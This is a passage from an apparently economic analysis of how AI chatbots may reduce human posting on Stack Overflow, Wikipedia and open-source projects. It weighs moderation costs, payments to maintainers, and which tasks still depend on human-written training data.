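Contributors respond to an audience, though perhaps not strongly enough to cause a collapse. In the upvote experiment on Stack Overflow, a vote that could raise a typical person's reputation by two-thirds made people only about 7% more likely to post again. That response is far weaker than the elasticity of 4 in the model of knowledge collapse. However, reputation is only part of what people gain from posting, and posting isn't the same as learning. On Wikipedia, the articles most similar to ChatGPT's output lost views relative to others but showed no clear loss of edits. People who earn their living from visitors, as Tailwind's developers do, probably respond much more strongly.

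Filtering takes no time in the shared-archive model, but it took time from Korean Wikipedia's reviewers and curl's maintainers. If the people who check machine text would otherwise have written articles or code, stricter moderation also reduces human contributions. Posting also fell on some Stack Exchange forums after they banned AI answers. Filtering therefore protects the human-written share of an archive more reliably than the amount people write.

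AI developers already pay specialists for new human work, and several companies compete for the same people, which should limit the buyer power in Dai and colleagues' model. Volunteers on sites like Stack Overflow don't receive the licence fees. Paying them directly might produce less new work than the models suggest, because money can weaken other reasons for helping.

Payments to open-source maintainers may be easier to arrange. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies record which packages their agents use and share subscription income with the maintainers, as Spotify does with musicians. Such records would also help measure how far current rewards are from the 84% in the model.

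AI's need for human input varies by task. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI can produce new and correct knowledge in games, mathematical proofs and other tasks where answers can be checked automatically. On other tasks, machine-written text may only repeat what people already knew. In programming, models did much worse on software changes made after their training data ended, and automatic tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

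AI training is most at risk when AI is good enough to keep people from posting on a forum but still depends on what they would have written. This could happen with questions about new software if a chatbot correctly answers the nine in ten that are routine, but the programmers who would have explained the tenth have stopped visiting the forum. AI that no longer depends on human input could still empty the forum, because more accurate AI attracts more of the forum's users. That would hurt people who relied on the forum but not AI training.
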